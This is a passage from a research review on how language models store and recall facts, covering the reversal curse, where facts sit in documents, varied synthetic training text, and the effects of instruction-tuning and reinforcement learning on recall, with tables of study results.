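Whether a fact counts as recalled depends on what the model has to do with it, and reversal is an extreme case. Networks that gave nearly everyone's date of birth correctly were right only 76% of the time about whether someone was born in an even-numbered month, even after fine-tuning on 10,000 people. Guessing gives 50%. The networks did little better than chance at picking which of two people had the "luckier" major, according to an invented ranking of 100 majors, even after 50,000 training examples. A larger model given 2.5 million examples also failed. When the networks first wrote out the two majors, accuracy rose above 99%.

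Changes in training have improved models' answers to reversed questions, which increasing their size did not. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. They argue that training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in the other order.

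### Which part of the advantage is storage?

Larger models very probably do store more facts from pre-training. They have more room, and when common text competes for that room, small models lose their rare facts first. A small model's low score on such facts may therefore be accurate.

Documents that a model has read exhaustively are a different case. Llama-2 7B had already brought the perplexity of the film articles down to 1, so 70B could store little more of them. Its lead must come mostly from better recall, along with prior knowledge and a better grasp of the questions. Here a small model's score can understate its knowledge in the strict sense, because its weights contain the answers it fails to give. But a larger model does not help when training has tied a fact to the wrong cue or to only one direction, as the biographies and the reversed questions show.

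## Does longer training help, or must the text vary?

Llama-2 7B kept answering more questions about the film articles correctly after its perplexity on them had reached 1, but it still got most of them wrong. It may have needed to read the articles more often, or to read the same facts in other texts, since each film had only one article. Both count as "more training", and many experiments change them together. Allen-Zhu and Li separated them using the invented biographies. With the number of training steps fixed, five shuffled rewordings per person raised the score from 9.7% to 96.6%. But those networks started from random weights and read sentences built from templates.

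### Facts that come late in a document

Saito, Sohn and colleagues tested repetition under nearly ideal conditions. In *Where is the answer?* (2024), they trained chat versions of Llama-2, which Meta had already instruction-tuned, on the opening sections of 2,385 Wikipedia articles about films. Each model went through the articles about 100 times, and the training batches also contained questions about 1,785 of the films. So this experiment had none of the four weaknesses that Jiang and colleagues listed. GPT-3.5 wrote each test question from a single sentence, so the researchers knew where in the article each answer was.

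| Exact match by position of the answer | 1st sentence | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary training | 40.9% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 10.7% | 14.9% |
| 7B, with noise | 60.1% | 26.9% | 23.4% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 21.3% | 30.4% |
| 70B, ordinary training | 65.3% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 27.8% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 31.7% |
| 70B, with noise | 70.8% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 39.5% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 46.2% |

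(The average gives every position equal weight, although most questions concern the early sentences.)

The first sentence of an encyclopaedia article tends to contain the simplest facts, so scores could drop after it just because the later questions are harder. To check, Saito and colleagues moved the first sentence of every article to second place, then third, and so on, trained a new model on each version, and always asked about that same sentence. The score fell as the sentence moved back, so position itself matters, though they think that harder facts also explain part of the drop in the table.

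Their explanation is similar to the one probing suggested for Allen-Zhu and Li's networks: the model uses all the earlier text as a cue for a fact, and a question doesn't supply those cues. Because an article's wording never changes, a fact in the fifth sentence can become tied to the exact four sentences before it. A fact in the first sentence has little before it except the title, which a question is likely to mention.

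Perplexity measurements support this. The articles as a whole had a perplexity of almost 1.00 for every model, so all of them had memorised the text. But when the researchers measured the moved sentence without the sentences that used to precede it, its perplexity was higher the later it had appeared in the article during training. So pretrained models can make this mistake on real articles too.

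The noise in the table is a way of making the cues unreliable. During training, a program replaces some of the input tokens with random ones but still requires the model to predict the original text:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x̃₁, …, x̃ₜ₋₁)

Here x̃ is the damaged text and xₜ the correct next token. The input might be "Editing river handled by", and the model must still predict "Jennifer". Since the damage differs each time, the model can't depend on any one earlier word. Training on damaged text doubled the 7B model's average, to about the level of a 70B model trained in the ordinary way.

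When Saito and colleagues also doubled the length of training, ordinary training gave better results mainly for answers in the first position, while training with noise gave better results at every position. Repetition apparently helps as long as the text varies slightly each time. Rewording the articles helped too, though less than noise did. Adding four ChatGPT rewordings of each article raised the 7B model's average from 14.9% to 21.9%, and combining them with noise raised it to 37.8%. The rewordings hardly helped with answers near the end, probably because ChatGPT mostly kept the sentences in their original order even when asked to change it.

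### The stages of learning a fact

How much training is enough also depends on how a network learns facts, which doesn't happen gradually. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked this learning from the first training step in a network with 44 million weights. They used biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, but generated a new one each time a person came up, with the sentences in random order and the wording drawn from 20 patterns per attribute. They tested the network on five other patterns it had never seen used for that person, so it couldn't succeed just by reciting a memorised sentence.

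The network went through three stages. It quickly learned which values are common, for example which cities people live in. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible from those statistics alone, without knowledge of any individual. Only after this plateau did it begin to link people to their own attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so larger collections need more training before the network starts to learn about individuals.

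During the plateau, the network was developing the mechanism for recall. A transformer uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the network to recall where James Frida Zhu lives, attention in the early layers has to gather the three parts of the name, the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) have to look up what goes with that name, and attention in the later layers has to pick out the city. Until attention in the later layers connects the city to the name, the error from a wrong prediction spreads over irrelevant words and does little to improve the lookup.

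To test this account, Zucchet and colleagues saved one network's attention patterns at different points in training and made a new network use them as it learned from scratch. The new network had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the first network's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from very early in training than with those of an untrained network, because early in training the network attends to the kind of attribute and attends little to the name.

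A test given during the plateau would correctly show almost no knowledge of individuals, because those facts aren't in the weights yet. Pretrained models such as Llama-2 presumably have most of this machinery already, which could be one concrete form of the head start that Jiang and colleagues suggested. It might also explain part of the benefit of the "celebrities" in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but knowledge of the rarer people then grew more slowly. The best schedule was to train on a small group first and then on everyone. Repeating people helped here, though the same biography was never repeated. When the researchers fixed the order of the sentences or used too few wordings, the network learned much less that carried over to new sentences.

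Their last experiment suggests that training for longer on new documents can erase what a model already knows. When they fine-tuned a trained network on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies later restored some of the lost knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, so the new facts probably overwrote the old ones in the feed-forward layers.

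### What repetition alone can do

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, make the best case for plain repetition. They invented facts such as "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross" and had models memorise them as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless made-up token used every time for the same relation. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the people, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Finally, they asked about the rest, using wordings the models had not seen.

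After 20 passes through 100 facts for each of five relations, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered ordinary prompts correctly 36% of the time. After one more pass through 50 of the facts, in a single wording, it scored 76% on facts left out of that pass. Looser scoring raised the second figure a little, since an answer counted if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. But the 50 facts could not have supplied the missing names, so those names must already have been in the weights. The test after the first 20 passes had detected only about half of what the model could later produce.

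More repetition in the first stage made the second stage work better. These are the results for 100 facts about authors:

| Passes in the first stage | Right when given the made-up token | Probability of the right answer there | Right on new wordings after the second stage | Probability of the right answer there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 0.12 | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.94 | 89% | 0.41 |
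| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 1.00 | 98% | 0.69 |

After six passes, the model completed every fact correctly, but further passes still helped with new wordings, much as they did for Llama-2 on the film articles. The gains shrink as the probability approaches 1, as expected when little loss is left to learn from. In the most extreme version, the second stage repeated one fact and one question eight times, and the model still scored 76% on new wordings of the author questions.

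The made-up token seems to stand for the relation. When the models memorised only pairs of names, without the token, the second stage failed. During the second stage, the model's internal representation of the token moved closer to that of ordinary prompts about the same relation (similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.71) but no closer to that of unrelated prompts. Wu and colleagues found improvements in all eight models they tested, which had 1 to 14 billion weights.

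The most likely reason this succeeded, when Allen-Zhu and Li's network failed after similar two-stage training, is that "Gene Finley [X]" contains only the person and the relation, so the model has no misleading cue to learn. Biographies and film articles contain many misleading cues. The experiment shows that repetition does not harm recall when the model links a fact to the right cue, but real documents rarely present that cue alone.

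Using a memorised fact as one step in a chain of reasoning is harder. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six Qwen and Llama models facts from biomedical and academic databases as questions and answers. One model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to say which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo.

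After 30 passes, the models answered 97 to almost 100% of the original questions correctly, but only 5 to 18% of the chained questions. They scored 77 to 98% when they had to name something that two memorised facts had in common, where the answer was the same as in training. Neither larger models nor full fine-tuning closed the gap on chained questions.

To look for the cause, Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the first item in the question (here, the embryo) from one layer to another and let the model continue from there. This adds no new information and leaves the weights unchanged. With the most effective choice of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, for example from 12.4% to 50.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Representations from early and late layers worked best when copied to the middle ones.

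They conclude that fine-tuning stores a fact where it is easy to recite, while multi-step reasoning takes place in the middle layers. As training continues, the usable information spreads through more of the network, and the model starts to answer multi-step questions if it reaches the layers used for reasoning. Sometimes the spread stops before then, because a model that has memorised its training questions has almost no loss left to drive further change. That would limit what repetition can achieve, however long training continues.

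Selecting the best layers after the fact makes the recovered share look larger than any practical method could achieve. Part of that share also comes from simply disturbing the model, since copying in a representation of an unrelated fact raised Qwen2.5-7B to 19.4%. Asking the same model to reason step by step, with no intervention, brought it to 39.0%, most of the way to 50.4%. The smaller Qwen models gained less from reasoning. Adding a training penalty that pulls the middle layers' representation towards the later layers' nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions for two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth for two Llama models.

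The results of these two studies are compatible, although their titles suggest a contradiction. Wu and colleagues mostly tested the same fact in new words, while Dai and colleagues tested combinations of facts. When Wu and colleagues also tested combinations, their model stayed at 14% through 15 passes and reached only 36% after 20. Jiang and colleagues' film questions asked for single facts in new words, so the kind of failure that Saito and colleagues found explains the errors on those questions better than a failure to chain facts does.

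### Writing new text about the same facts

If a fixed text gives misleading cues, the obvious remedy is to have a language model write more text about the same facts. Paraphrasing is the simplest way, but Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, argue that it produces too little variety. In their method, a model first reads a document and proposes ways of studying it, such as putting the events on a timeline, linking them to related ideas, inventing an analogy or quizzing itself. It then applies each strategy separately, writing a new text each time. The same model or another one then trains on these texts.

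They tried this on SimpleWikiQA, a set of 3,449 obscure questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. All the models in the table started as Llama 3.1 8B, and each training run lasted 20,000 steps. The three methods that generate text each produced about 4 billion words.

| Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleWikiQA | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 7.4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
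| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, not told about the test | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, told to expect a trivia test | 66.3% |
| Before training, with the document supplied | 65.9% |

Knowing about the test made little difference, so the method doesn't work mainly by preparing the model for one kind of question. The match with the open-book score is less impressive than it looks, because Llama 3.1 8B is a base model and isn't very good at answering from a document it is given. The instruction-tuned 70B version scored 90.6% with the document supplied.

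Scores tended to be higher when the study texts were more varied, measured by how few phrases the texts about one document shared. Paraphrases resembled one another closely, as did generated questions, and the benefit of both levelled off, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. How often the texts mentioned the tested facts does not seem to explain the scores. The researchers had a model judge how many of 100 questions the generated texts could answer. All the methods covered most of the answers after about 75 texts per document, and the generated questions covered the most but led to lower scores.

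The model that scored 66.3% trained on text from an 8B model. Text from a 70B model led to a slightly lower score of 62.3%, so the facts did not come from a more knowledgeable model either.

When Lin and colleagues applied the method to a larger collection, adding 16 times as many Wikipedia documents, the score on the original questions fell sharply. The wrong answers were often close to correct. For example, when asked who received an IEEE award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. A much higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pre-training text restored the score, though the researchers don't know why the ordinary text helps. They then used the method on all 6 million Wikipedia articles to generate a trillion tokens. The resulting 8B model scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights scored 17.1%.

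### Rearranging what a document says

An earlier method, EntiGraph, creates variety in a more mechanical way. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in a document and then describe how each pair or group of three is related. This produced 455 million tokens from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. The test was QuALITY, which has 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about these texts.

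Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% before training and 56.2% after training on the EntiGraph text. It scored 60.4% when it could search the original texts instead, so training produced 80% of the improvement that search did. Training on the original texts alone lowered its score, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes. Plain rewordings helped, but far less as the researchers added more. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the original texts, so the gain is unlikely to have come from what GPT-4 already knew.

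Yang and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why rewriting can help without adding information. Suppose a document says that Jennifer Lame edited *Oppenheimer* and, elsewhere, that Christopher Nolan directed it. A model that only memorises what it reads has a link from Lame to the film and one from Nolan to the film, but none between the two people. A generated text about Lame and Nolan supplies it. If each step of generation picks a random pair and writes out the chain that connects them, the share of links the model knows after t steps is roughly

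share known ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links stated in the source, C is the share that some chain of statements can reach, μₖ is the proportion of pairs of type k, and aₖ is the chance that one step fills in a pair of that type. The share of links covered grows steadily at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off once the generator has written out everything that follows from the source. The formula fits the measured scores closely up to 455 million tokens, but a curve this flexible would fit many processes.

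*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of two follow-up studies from March 2026, replaced the elaborate pipelines with seven fixed instructions, for example to explain a passage like a teacher, draw out its implications or write a discussion between two readers. It used the same 200 SQuAD passages as *Self-Adapting Language Models*, in which Qwen2.5-7B gained nothing from ordinary training, but adding five sets of implications per passage, written by the model itself, raised the score from 32.2% to 41.0%. In *SPA*, with up to 3,200 texts per passage, also generated by Qwen2.5-7B, the closed-book score reached 91.3%, almost matching the 91.4% that the model scored when it was given the passages without having been trained on them.

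At this scale, plain rephrasing reached 86.9%, which doesn't fit the claim that paraphrases soon stop helping. This may be because the passages average about 150 tokens, so every rewording restates nearly every fact, while a paraphrase of a long article can leave out the detail needed to answer an obscure question. The ranking of methods also depends on the material. Active Reading almost matched the seven instructions on SQuAD, but on QuALITY it scored 51.8%, compared with 56.2% for EntiGraph and 57.0% for the seven instructions.

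Some kinds of variety are more useful than others. When Tang and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed at 22 million tokens, single instructions led to scores between 79.0% and 85.5%, and all seven together led to 87.7%. Two of them, implications and demanding questions with answers, did as well as the full set, at 88.2%.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) arrived at a similar combination in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens of generated text about the QuALITY stories. With generated documents alone or generated questions alone, the model's score levelled off below what it achieved with retrieval. With an equal mix of the two, the score kept rising and reached 67.0%, slightly better than with retrieval.

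The researchers then replaced the questions about the stories with questions about medical records from another dataset. The new questions contained no facts about the stories, but adding them to the generated documents still improved the score. So some of the benefit comes from practice in recalling facts, or from storing the stories in a more usable form. Questions about the stories improved the score more, so they probably taught the model facts as well.

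Model size also affected how much generated text was needed to match retrieval. According to curves that Han and colleagues fitted for four Qwen3 models, the 14B model would need 102 times as much text as the originals contained, and the 1.7B model 813 times as much. Both figures are extrapolated well beyond the largest of these runs, but they agree with the Llama-2 results in that a larger model gains more from the same text.

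### Was varied text what the earlier studies lacked?

Jiang and colleagues don't mention varying the text in their footnote, which looks like a serious omission given the newer results. In each row below, the model and the source documents stay the same.

| Model and test | Before training | Originals only | Varied text | Documents available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SimpleWikiQA | 7.4% | 15.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
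| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD passages | 31.3% | 32.2% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, QuALITY | 39.5% | below 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |

(The "originals only" figure for Qwen comes from *Self-Adapting Language Models*, where the model scored 32.7% before training.)

Models with 7 or 8 billion weights could evidently learn most of these facts, so their size was not what limited them. Repetition is harder to rule out as the explanation, because the varied texts also restate each fact hundreds or thousands of times, far more often than in any of the earlier studies. The most useful comparison here is on SimpleWikiQA, where the model that reread the original texts scored 50 points lower than the one trained on varied texts for the same number of steps. Together with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, this result shows that repeating a fact many times in the same words can't replace stating it in different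 words.

Lack of variety explains some of the earlier results better than others. BART hardly memorised the full set of SQuAD passages, so its first problem there was too little training. On the set of 547 passages, it could recite most of the answers but still failed nearly all the questions, and a lack of variety is a likely cause. Rewordings helped all three models that Ovadia and colleagues tested. Jang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues gave their models so few passes that either too little training or too little variety could explain their results. A good test would be to train BART on the 547 passages twice for the same number of steps, once with the originals and once with rewordings. For models of 7 billion weights or more that have memorised their documents, the evidence already favours variety over size or further repetition.

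That would still not mean that the earlier tests overlooked knowledge, because the higher score belongs to a different model, as with pre-instruction-tuning. In the EntiGraph model, the entire gain consists of links that a model trained on the source alone never stored. This is too simple for real models. Llama and Qwen had probably been trained on the Wikipedia pages already, so some of the new answers may be old facts that became easier to recall. But a text that restates a fact could also have taught it, so the higher score doesn't show whether the model learned the fact or only became better at recalling it.

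Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving most facts out of the second stage, so their result is evidence of knowledge that tests miss, while the much higher scores from varied text are not. The same method would work on documents. Researchers could train a model on repeated articles, give it varied texts about half of them, and ask it about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrity experiment comes close to this, since varied text about celebrities improved the answers about other people. But the network read about both groups at the same time, so the text about celebrities could have changed how it stored facts about everyone else.

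## Does instruction-tuning reveal knowledge, add it or hide it?

The last of Jiang and colleagues' four factors is a lack of instruction-tuning. Developers tune models to answer questions, so a tuned model ought to show more of what it knows. It often seems to when answers are scored by exact match. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked 31 models 2,000 short questions, which the researchers had checked by hand against Wikipedia. LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, scored 14.65%, while Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, scored 24.65%.

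The researchers also counted how often the right answer appeared anywhere in the output. On this measure LLaMA was slightly ahead.

| | LLaMA-7B (base) | Vicuna-7B (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, no example in the prompt | 14.65% | 24.65% |
| Answer appears in the output, no example | 35.20% | 33.25% |
| Exact match, one example in the prompt | 33.25% | 31.15% |
| Answer appears in the output, one example | 34.15% | 33.80% |

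LLaMA produced the right answer to 704 questions, but exact match rejected 411 of those outputs. Vicuna produced the right answer to 665, and exact match rejected 172. Untuned models tend to keep writing after the answer, which exact match doesn't allow. Vicuna's lead of 200 questions under exact match came entirely from its shorter answers.

The looser count can favour wordy models, but the third row of the table suggests that this had little effect here. Given just one example of a question with a short answer, LLaMA answered briefly and scored 33.25% by exact match. That was more than double its score without the example, with no change to its weights.

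With ten examples in the prompt, the base model beat its tuned version on both measures in ten pairs, which ranged from 7 billion to 180 billion weights. In an eleventh pair, Google's UL2 and Flan-UL2 were level. The results were less uniform without examples. On the looser measure, the tuned version of Falcon-40B scored 40.25% and the base model 30.90%, but with one example in the prompt the tuned version led by only a quarter of a percentage point.

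### Taking the question away

A model can misread a question even when the prompt includes examples, so Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) removed the question in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*. To test whether a model knows when Einstein was born, they give it a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model has to work out from the pairs that the numbers are birth years.

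The real lists contain 50 pairs. The model doesn't have to write anything. Instead, the researchers calculate the probability it gives to the right answer and to 99 wrong ones of the same kind, such as other years. For an answer y made of tokens y₁, …, yₙ,

P(y | list) = p(y₁ | list) · p(y₂ | list, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | list, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The model counts as knowing the fact if it gives the right answer the highest probability of the 100 options. Random guessing would score 1%, and a model can't fail by answering in the wrong format. Under this scoring, four base models averaged 78% on twelve relations with these lists and 71% with human-written prompts. The lists still worked when they included examples that the model didn't know, but false examples, such as a wrong birth year for a famous scientist, lowered the probability of right answers near them in the list.

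Wu, Khan and colleagues used the method to test 35 base models and 14 tuned ones on 20,000 facts. Almost every tuned model scored lower than its base version. The base models already knew most of the facts that the tuned models knew, so tuning had added few of them.

This comparison may put tuned models at a disadvantage, because a bare list looks like the raw text that base models learned from, and chat training moves a model away from such text. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked base and tuned models for the areas of 100 places such as lakes. The base models completed sentences such as "The area of X is", while the tuned models were tested both in their chat format and on the same kind of sentence. Each model answered several times, and its most frequent answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure.

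| Model | Base | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Right answer in at least one sample, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% and 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% and 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% and 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% and 87% |

The prompt style made little difference to the tuned models, so it doesn't explain their lower scores. The drop in score after tuning ranged from 8 points for Gemma 2 27B to 29 for Gemma 3 27B, a model of the same size from the next generation. Instruction-tuning in general can't explain a difference that large between two tuned models, so the size of the drop must depend on what the developers did in each case.

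The last column helps separate two kinds of failure. Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo still produced the right answer almost as often as their base versions when given several tries, so they had mostly become worse at putting it first. The Gemma 3 models often didn't produce it at all. Khalil and Mourad conclude that these models forgot facts, but each model gave only 8 to 12 answers to each wording of a question, and an answer missing from so few samples may still be in the weights. The percentages are also a little too high, because the researchers picked each model's best wording using the same 100 places.

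Across the six kinds of fact that the full system covered, the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 out of 1 and the tuned version scored 0.568. The base model led by 0.20 on areas but by only 0.01 on which countries share a border. Tuning seems to have lowered scores most where the answer was an exact number.

A model can lose some correct answers during tuning and gain others, which a comparison of total scores can hide. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts these losses and gains separately. On knowledge questions, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 6.8% and gained 13.3%, while the 14-billion-parameter version lost 23.4% and gained 5.1%. In both models, tuning hid or erased some answers and revealed or added others.

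### Tuning on unfamiliar facts

One cause of the losses is what the tuning questions are about. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first sorted questions by how well a base version of Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of four examples. Each time, they recorded the model's likeliest answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

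- highly known: the likeliest answer was right every time
- maybe known: it was right some of the time
- weakly known: it was never right, but some of the samples were
- unknown: neither the likeliest answer nor any sample was ever right

The researchers fine-tuned each copy of the model on questions from a single group, then gave every copy the same test, which contained none of the tuning questions. They scored each copy at its best point, usually after five to ten passes through its tuning questions, and again after 50 passes, when it had learned all of its tuning answers.

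| Tuning questions | Test score at the best point | Test score after 50 passes | Score on highly known test questions after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

All the copies started with the same weights and so the same stored facts, but their scores ranged from 25.8% to 43.6%. Learning facts the original model didn't know did the most harm. After 50 passes, the copy tuned on those facts missed nearly half of the questions that the original model had always answered correctly. Tuning worked best on questions the model answered correctly only sometimes, perhaps because it gave the model practice in producing facts it recalled less reliably.

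The damage came late, because the model learned unknown answers much more slowly than known ones. Gekhman and colleagues mixed the groups in different proportions and found that a straight-line formula fitted the test scores well:

test score = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known answers learned / all tuning questions) − 8.3 · (unknown answers learned / all tuning questions)

If the model learns all the tuning facts, the formula gives 44.2% when all of them are known and 36.4% when half are unknown. Stopping early avoids most of this drop, because by then the model has learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones.

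Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in newer models. They tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know. Its accuracy on other facts it knew well rose to 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

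The effect also appeared with real instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general requests and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on a set of facts outside the training data was 82.0% before tuning, peaked at 86.9% across the training runs, and ended at 79.5% with ordinary tuning. Tuning would therefore seem to reveal knowledge if the model were tested at the peak, but to hide or destroy it if the model were tested at the end.

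The new facts seem to interfere with old ones that resemble them. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random codes replaced the city-like names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. If the weights had run out of room, the model would have forgotten old facts in both cases.

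### Hidden or erased?

A wrong answer after tuning could mean that training overwrote the fact, or that the model still stores the fact but no longer uses it. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) describes how the second could happen. When asked for Edwin Wallock's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about Wallock, or it can ignore the name and answer "actor", which is a common answer to questions about occupations. If the tuning data contain many people about whom the model has stored very little, their names don't help it predict the answers, and training strengthens the shortcut. The model then attends less to names in general, including names it knows something about.

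They proved that this can happen in a simplified transformer with one layer. In that model, the strength with which a fact is stored is a number S that depends only on the weights linking a subject to its answer. The model gets the fact wrong when

attention to the subject ≤ d / S

where d is a constant. Suppose d is 1. A fact with S = 10 survives until attention to the subject falls to 0.1, but a fact with S = 2 is lost at 0.5. Changing only the attention weights can therefore suppress weakly stored facts while leaving all of them in place.

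To test the idea on Llama-2-7B, Ghosal and colleagues built two tuning sets with identical answers. In both sets, the answer was "USA" to every question about a country, "soccer" to every question about a sport, and "actor" to every question about an occupation. The questions in one set were about well-known subjects such as Chrysler, and those in the other were about obscure ones such as Wallock. The test used only questions with other answers, so a model that had learned to repeat the three tuning answers would fail.

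The model scored 44.5% after tuning on well-known subjects and 37.4% after tuning on obscure ones. It also paid less attention to the subject's name in the second case, as the theory predicts. Before tuning, it scored 20.1% when given only the question, with no examples. Compared with that test, even tuning on obscure subjects revealed more knowledge than it hid. The gap between the two tuned models was widest on less popular test subjects, so tuning a model on obscure people is a bad way to find out what it has stored about other obscure people.

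If tuning mostly hides facts, a better prompt should recover them. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either facts it already knew or facts it didn't, until it had learned them fully. They then tested each version with plain questions and with prompts that included solved examples, some with written-out reasoning.

| Test and prompt | Tuned on unknown facts | Tuned on known facts | Gap |
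|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions, plain | 24.80% | 38.50% | 13.70 points |
| EntityQuestions, with examples | 38.95% | 42.20% | 3.25 points |
| PopQA, plain | 26.98% | 35.55% | 8.57 points |
| PopQA, with examples | 37.89% | 38.66% | 0.77 points |
| MMLU, plain | 33.90% | 37.10% | 3.20 points |
| MMLU, with examples | 54.60% | 67.86% | 13.26 points |

Examples in the prompt closed 76% of the gap on EntityQuestions and 91% on PopQA, the two collections of simple factual questions. The weights didn't change, so most of the missing answers were hidden rather than erased. However, Gong and colleagues chose the set of examples that worked best for the model tuned on unknown facts, so the remaining gap looks smaller than it would with a typical prompt.

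The opposite happened on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Examples raised both models' scores by at least 20 points but helped the model tuned on known facts more. Without examples, both models probably scored low because they had trouble with the format, which would have hidden most of the difference between them.

In Khalil and Mourad's tests of the full system, the tuned Gemma 3 models scored lower than the untuned ones on all six kinds of fact, even though the prompts included solved examples. A company's tuning uses far more data and several kinds of training, so it may do damage that tuning on a few thousand questions doesn't.

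### Reinforcement learning

Some training methods bring out answers much better than ordinary tuning does. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers to a question, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models to answer factual questions without reasoning first. They removed every test question that concerned the same fact as a training question, even if the wording differed.

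| Natural Questions | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.15% | 29.45% | 46.39% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.79% | 25.39% | 36.91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.42% | 23.67% | 34.12% |

To see where the new answers came from, the researchers had each model answer every test question 128 times before reinforcement learning, then looked at the questions where the model's most likely answer was wrong. Training fixed about 84% of these questions when the right answer had appeared in at least 65 of the 128 samples, about 52% when it had appeared in 9 to 16, and only 6 to 13% when it had never appeared. With 256 attempts per question, the original models could usually produce the same facts as the trained ones. The training had mainly turned answers that the models already gave occasionally into their most likely answers.

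The training did not improve accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions on which the models scored about 4 or 5% beforehand. The models may not have stored those facts, or they may have produced the correct answers too rarely for the training to reward them.

The most useful training questions were the ones whose answers had never appeared in 128 samples. Training on these alone, about 18% of the data, produced about 83% of the improvement. This seems to contradict Gekhman and colleagues, who found that training on unknown questions does harm. The results probably differ because the training signals differ. Ordinary tuning makes the model imitate an answer even if it has nothing stored to support it. Reinforcement learning can only reward an answer that the model has produced itself, so it strengthens whatever process produced it.

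The models in this experiment had already been instruction-tuned. That earlier tuning may have weakened their access to some of their knowledge, and some of the improvement may have come from restoring it.

### Identical facts, different practice

In all of these experiments, the models had learned the facts during pre-training, where nobody controlled how often or in what form they appeared. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, controlled both. They made up 2,000 countries and their capitals, and trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a base model with 410 million weights, in two stages:

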